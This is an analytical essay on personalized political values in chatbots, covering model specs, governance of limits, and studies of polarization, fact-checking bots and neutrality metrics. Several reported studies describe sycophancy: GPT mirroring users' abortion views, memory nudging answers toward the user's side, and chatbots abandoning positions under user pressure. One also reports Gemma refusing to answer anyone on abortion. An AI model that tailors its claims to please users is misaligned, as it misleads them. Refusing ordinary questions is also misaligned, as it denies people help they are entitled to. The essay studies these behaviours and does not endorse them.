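OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That share is small partly because most conversations aren't about politics. If 1 percent of responses were political, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones. OpenAI itself wrote the definition of bias, chose the questions and supplied the grader.

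In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec, as Newsroom America reported in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The document now asks models to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and transparent, respect human agency, and show care. The rule for political answers changed little. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that preference from what it thinks they want to hear. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), judges the new version similar to the old one, both philosophically and practically.

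The new material on memory is more relevant here. GPT, as the Spec now calls the model, should carry a user's stated preferences into later conversations, but it must distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. GPT would violate the Spec by placing the order straight away or by flatly refusing. It should ask whether the user means to make an exception. The political equivalent might be a progressive who asked GPT to challenge progressive arguments and later wants a speech with no counterarguments. GPT shouldn't silently decide which request reflects the person's real wishes. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency.

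A user may change the style, perspective and opinions in a political answer, but cannot remove the root rules or the extra protections for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's red lines, which no use of its models may cross, include persecution, terrorism and mass surveillance. OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity. Outside developers have more freedom, so a partisan organization could build a one-sided chatbot on the same model.

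Anthropic's rules lead to a similar result for most users. Under the constitution it published in January 2026, Claude gives balanced information by default, generally keeps its political opinions to itself, and makes the best case for most viewpoints on request. Companies that build products on Claude can change these defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust Claude within what those companies allow. The main difference is the method. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A user can look up a rule and argue about whether the model broke it, which is harder with a description of good character.

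### Who sets the bounds, and by what right

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that each user should be able to customize AI "up to limits defined by society", but in practice OpenAI defines those limits. It has published eight versions of the Model Spec since May 2024, and it decides which level each principle belongs to. In October 2026, for example, it moved a principle about controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the root level to the user level. That change was unrelated to politics, but the company could move its principle on objectivity the same way.

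Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues examined this problem in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models…* (2024). They expect personalization to make chatbots more useful, give people more autonomy and represent groups that a single average leaves out. They also warn of overreliance on the chatbot, malicious use, political polarization and threats to privacy. They propose three tiers of bounds, in which governments set limits for every system, companies add their own restrictions, and users adjust whatever remains.

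Each tier has a different claim to authority. Elected governments can claim a public mandate. Companies own the systems and may be liable for harm. Users have a right to form their own opinions, but not to harm others. The framework works well for cases like bomb-making instructions, which laws and company rules can both prohibit. It helps much less with partisan answers, because most of them are legal and an American government that dictated a private chatbot's politics would face First Amendment objections. The company therefore makes nearly all the decisions that matter in this dispute, although it has the weakest public mandate of the three.

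Later work has refined the problem more than solved it. Iason Gabriel and colleagues argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) that alignment involves the user, the developer and society as well as the AI system, and that an assistant can be misaligned by favoring one of them too much. On this view, a chatbot that faithfully serves a partisan user could still be misaligned if it harmed other people, but someone has to decide how much favoring is too much. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026) that developers around the world now publish documents like OpenAI's, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

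A company can defend its limits more easily if it bases them on harm to other people and applies them equally to both sides. Anthropic already tests Claude for political bias with paired prompts, which make matching requests from opposing political perspectives. An outside group could test user settings the same way, by giving a conservative and a progressive assistant equivalent requests and comparing what each refuses. Any unequal treatment would give users a specific complaint to make, although passing the test wouldn't prove that the limits were in the right place.

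Some would reply that a company needs no further mandate, because people who dislike its bounds can go elsewhere. Mowshowitz asks a related question in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*: whether capable open models, which anyone can download and modify, make the Spec irrelevant. The Spec still matters for the many people who stay with ChatGPT, but open models limit what its bounds can achieve. A user who wants a chatbot to assert a political falsehood can find or build one that will, and strict bounds give that user a reason to leave.

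## Whether user-set values reduce or deepen political division

People who dislike a chatbot's politics can already leave for a rival, so a company that offers political settings is partly trying to keep them. Supporters can argue that this is good for politics too. If conservatives and progressives can each have the assistant they want, neither side has to win the fight over the default. By staying on one product, they also have the same limits, the same facts if the company insists on it, and an easy way to ask for the other side's view, none of which is guaranteed if they use rival chatbots.

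Critics can reply that if a setting gives each side its own answers, two neighbors could use ChatGPT every day and never read the same account of an election. According to the echo-chamber argument, people who mostly hear their own opinions grow surer of them and understand their opponents less. OpenAI worried about something similar in 2023. One adjustable chatbot might even be worse than separate partisan ones, because someone who signs up for Gab's Arya knows what politics it advertises, while someone who changed a ChatGPT setting a year ago may have come to think of the answers as neutral.

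Both arguments combine several separate questions. Different answers matter less if nobody's beliefs change, and people can disagree more about policy without disliking each other more. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that views moved apart while hostility eased. Settings would deepen division in the way critics fear only if people chose their own side's version, the answers differed, and those answers changed what people believe or how they feel about opponents. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

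### Which version people choose

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on the same model, GPT-5.1. One was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles and searched only left-leaning news sites, and the other had right-leaning instructions and sources. This setup is close to one product with two political settings. In the second of two experiments, 293 Americans chose one of the bots to check eight political headlines. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4 percent of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

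That supports the critics, though less than it first seems to. More than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning bot. The menu described each bot by listing example news outlets, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, so some people may have been choosing sources they considered reliable rather than a political ally. The menu also had no balanced bot, so moderates who might have wanted one had to pick a side. The experiment therefore shows which partisan bot people prefer, but not how many would turn on a partisan setting if they could leave it off.

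### How much the answers change

The most realistic evidence comes from people's own accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, ChatGPT answered the same election questions four times in each user's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models then scored the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (most pro-Democratic) to +3 (most pro-Republican), without being told which answers were personalized.

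With memory on, answers moved toward the user's side by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an answer written with memory would favor the user's side more than one written without it about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if memory had no effect. ChatGPT made an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions that asked for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

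A shift this small is far from creating two separate realities, though it could still matter across millions of conversations, and a few users' answers may have shifted much more than the average. The audit also tested inferred personalization, where users don't have to ask for partisan answers. Telling ChatGPT to answer as a conservative should change its answers much more, so the audit can't show how far apart user-set values would push them.

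Chatbots can adapt more when users press them. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, asked about a topic and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT mirrored each user's position, Google's Gemma refused to answer anyone, and Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time, without taking their side, and almost never answered anyone else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position whoever was asking.

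A chatbot can therefore treat one side differently without either side requesting it. The imbalance doesn't always favor conservatives. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) found in nearly 150,000 simulated conversations that models were more receptive to left-leaning users, even when users on the left and right defended the same position. Inferred personalization could easily lead to new complaints about bias. An explicit setting has an advantage because a company can offer the same choice to both sides.

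Even explicit instructions can change a chatbot's answers in ways the user didn't request. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT four opinions, on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs, through either custom instructions or memory, without naming a party. They then asked it eight questions about other subjects. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT with Republican-style custom instructions suggested finishing border barriers, although none of the four opinions was about immigration. With Democratic-style instructions, it suggested automatic voter registration and an end to gerrymandering. Memory and custom instructions had broadly similar effects. Answers about how climate change affects the world were much the same regardless of the opinions provided.

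This small study tested GPT-4o, now an old model, and some of the differences were surely due to chance. The two Republican versions shared only 23 percent of their combined vocabulary on average, about the same as a Republican and a Democratic version did. Still, the border example points to a practical problem for users, who may set one value and get several others with it. The custom instructions described a user's opinions on four subjects, and ChatGPT filled in more of a party platform.

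### What the answers do to beliefs

He and colleagues also measured whether their bots changed people's minds. Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after asking a bot about it. In the first experiment, 412 people used both bots in turn. When a bot correctly called a headline true, trust rose by an average of 0.93 points, and when it correctly called one false, trust fell by 0.78. This largely held even when the bot's politics were opposed to the user's. But when a true headline was politically unwelcome, a bot that seemed far from the user's views raised trust modestly less.

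This is good evidence against the idea that partisans simply dismiss the other side's chatbot. But they also believed the bots' mistakes. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by 0.96 points, about as much as it rose when the bot was right. Mistakes were fairly rare, partly because both bots had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. The left-leaning bot correctly labeled 88 to 91 percent of true headlines, compared with 80 to 86 percent for the right-leaning bot. Both bots used the same model, so their instructions and restricted sources seem to have caused the difference in accuracy. A company that promises its settings won't alter facts should be wary of letting a political setting decide which sources the chatbot uses.

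Choosing a bot may also have opened a gap in beliefs. Before using the bots, liberals and conservatives trusted true headlines from reputable news agencies to a similar degree. In the experiment where people chose their own bot, conservatives trusted those headlines less than liberals did afterward, even when the bot had labeled them correctly. He and colleagues report no such gap from the experiment in which everyone used both bots. The difference was small, and they suggest that conservatives' distrust of fact-checking sites may partly explain it, but it is the kind of result we would expect if the echo-chamber argument were right.

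Opinions seem harder to move than trust in a headline. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied 266 people, some of whom debated a controversial topic with a chatbot while others only read a statement. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved substantially toward the user's. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user increased both shifts. Chatbots that stop disagreeing with people may therefore be a more immediate danger than chatbots that convert them to new views.

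Whether personalization has this effect may depend on the chatbot's role. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with short descriptions of users' backgrounds and personalities, but not their politics. Personalized answers were generally warmer. Personalization also made the models more willing to challenge the user's description of a problem when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position in debates. In a longer test, one model abandoned its position more often when its opponent argued from personal experience. If politics works the same way, a chatbot set up as a like-minded debating partner would be riskier than one set up as an adviser that knows the user's values.

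### Talking to the other side

A chatbot that can speak for a user's own party can also speak for the opposing one. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,960 American partisans, using bots that played a typical member of the other party. Participants were much less reluctant to talk to a bot than to a person. On average, they found discussing immigration with a live opponent for three minutes as unappealing as contemplating their own death for 9.65 minutes, compared with 5.06 minutes when the opponent was a bot.

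The conversations also did some good. In one study, ten minutes with a bot from the other party raised people's warmth toward that party by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, though most of the gain had faded a week later. In another, participants had to choose between a short conversation with a real opponent and three minutes of reflecting on death. Of those who had just talked to an opposing bot, 67 percent chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent of those who had talked to a bot about cats and dogs. On environmental questions, both parties' bots expressed more extreme views than the real partisans they represented, but Democrats still learned something because their own ideas about Republicans were even further from the truth.

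*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,983 Democrats and Republicans that varied a bot's party and its opinions separately. It measured hostility as the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one, on 100-point scales. Compared with a same-party bot that agreed with them, an other-party bot that agreed reduced the gap by 5.3 points. A same-party bot that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly by making people cooler toward their own party. Neither conversation changed people's positions on the issue they discussed, and most of the effects had disappeared a month later.

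So the same steering can reduce or deepen political division, depending on whose views the user asks for. But participants were most satisfied with the same-party bot that agreed with them, and many people would probably choose that setting if given the choice.

Even so, the study doesn't show that an agreeable bot does harm. Kim and colleagues used it as the baseline for their comparisons, so the results can't show whether it leaves people more hostile than no conversation would. The echo-chamber argument depends most on the claim that it does, and the evidence for that claim is thin. Months of agreement might have effects that a single short chat doesn't, but these experiments were too brief to test that.

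### The case against personalized voting advice

Some people who accept political settings in general may still not want them to shape voting advice. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) consider chatbots that help voters learn about elections. A chatbot could tailor its recommendations to each user's political leaning, a form of steerable pluralism. Peter and Devlin think this could be a mistake because it might polarize voters, as media that confirm their existing views can. They also oppose letting each party run its own model to inform citizens. They favor Overton pluralism, with the range of reasonable answers drawn from sources selected by democratic institutions, trusted third parties or a group of political parties.

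But good advice can't ignore the voter. One question in the Princeton audit was written from the point of view of a Texas voter who cared most about the cost of living and asked whom to support for the Senate. A useful answer has to take that priority seriously, which it can do by explaining what each candidate proposes to do about prices, without guessing the voter's party and playing down the candidate they would probably dislike. The objection is persuasive when a chatbot selects evidence to suit someone's party, but much weaker when the chatbot uses priorities the voter has stated.

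Peter and Devlin's alternative also brings back the problem of who sets the limits. They accept that a central authority might have to settle disagreements about the system, and voters who distrust the government in power may not see that as better than having a company do it.

### Would people settle for balance?

Political settings would matter less if most people were happy with a balanced answer. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 divisive issues. Each participant gave their position on four issues and rated one AI answer about each, without knowing which model had written it or what instructions the model had received. The researchers converted approval to a scale from 0 to 1.

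They define a neutral answer as the one with maximum equal approval. To find it, one first discards any answer that another answer beats, meaning that the other does better with one side and at least as well with the other side. The answers that survive form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is the one on that frontier with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides:

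y* = argmin |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, over every answer y on the frontier P(x)

Here x is the question, and s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores. The study's average scores make a convenient example if one treats them as scores for five answers to a single question:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
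| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The gap in approval between the two sides is the same for Grok's default as for the balanced answer, but both sides like the balanced answer more, so the first step removes Grok's default. Of the four remaining answers, the balanced answer has the smallest gap. Without the first step, an answer that everyone disliked equally could count as perfectly neutral. When Stray and colleagues applied the definition to each issue separately, the balanced answer won on 60 percent of them.

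The balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph and included a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. On average, each group's approval was 0.06 points, or about 8 percent, lower for these answers than for answers that took its own side. But conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14 percent on defunding the police. According to Stray and colleagues, these larger drops came from people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". People who feel that way are the most likely to choose a partisan setting or a partisan rival.

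Even they may not want all of a party's positions. Many participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions, and opinions on labor unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main divide between left and right. A single "conservative" switch would therefore express views that some of its users don't hold.

Survey approval is a less certain guide to which product people choose. Approval did correlate with participants' saying they would use the model in future, but they didn't have to act on that answer, and nobody compared a balanced answer with a partisan one side by side. A small loss of approval could also lead many people to switch, because the 8 percent figure measures how much approval people give up by staying, not how many would leave. If every conservative liked a conservative assistant's answers 8 percent more and the products were otherwise identical, all of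 them would have a reason to switch.

In practice, the products differ. Someone who uses ChatGPT mainly for work may accept a balanced answer on abortion because ChatGPT does their other tasks well. The small average loss is therefore encouraging for a company with a strong general product, but less so for one whose users come mostly to argue about politics. A better test would offer real users a balanced default and a setting for each side, then record which they chose and whether they still used it several months later.
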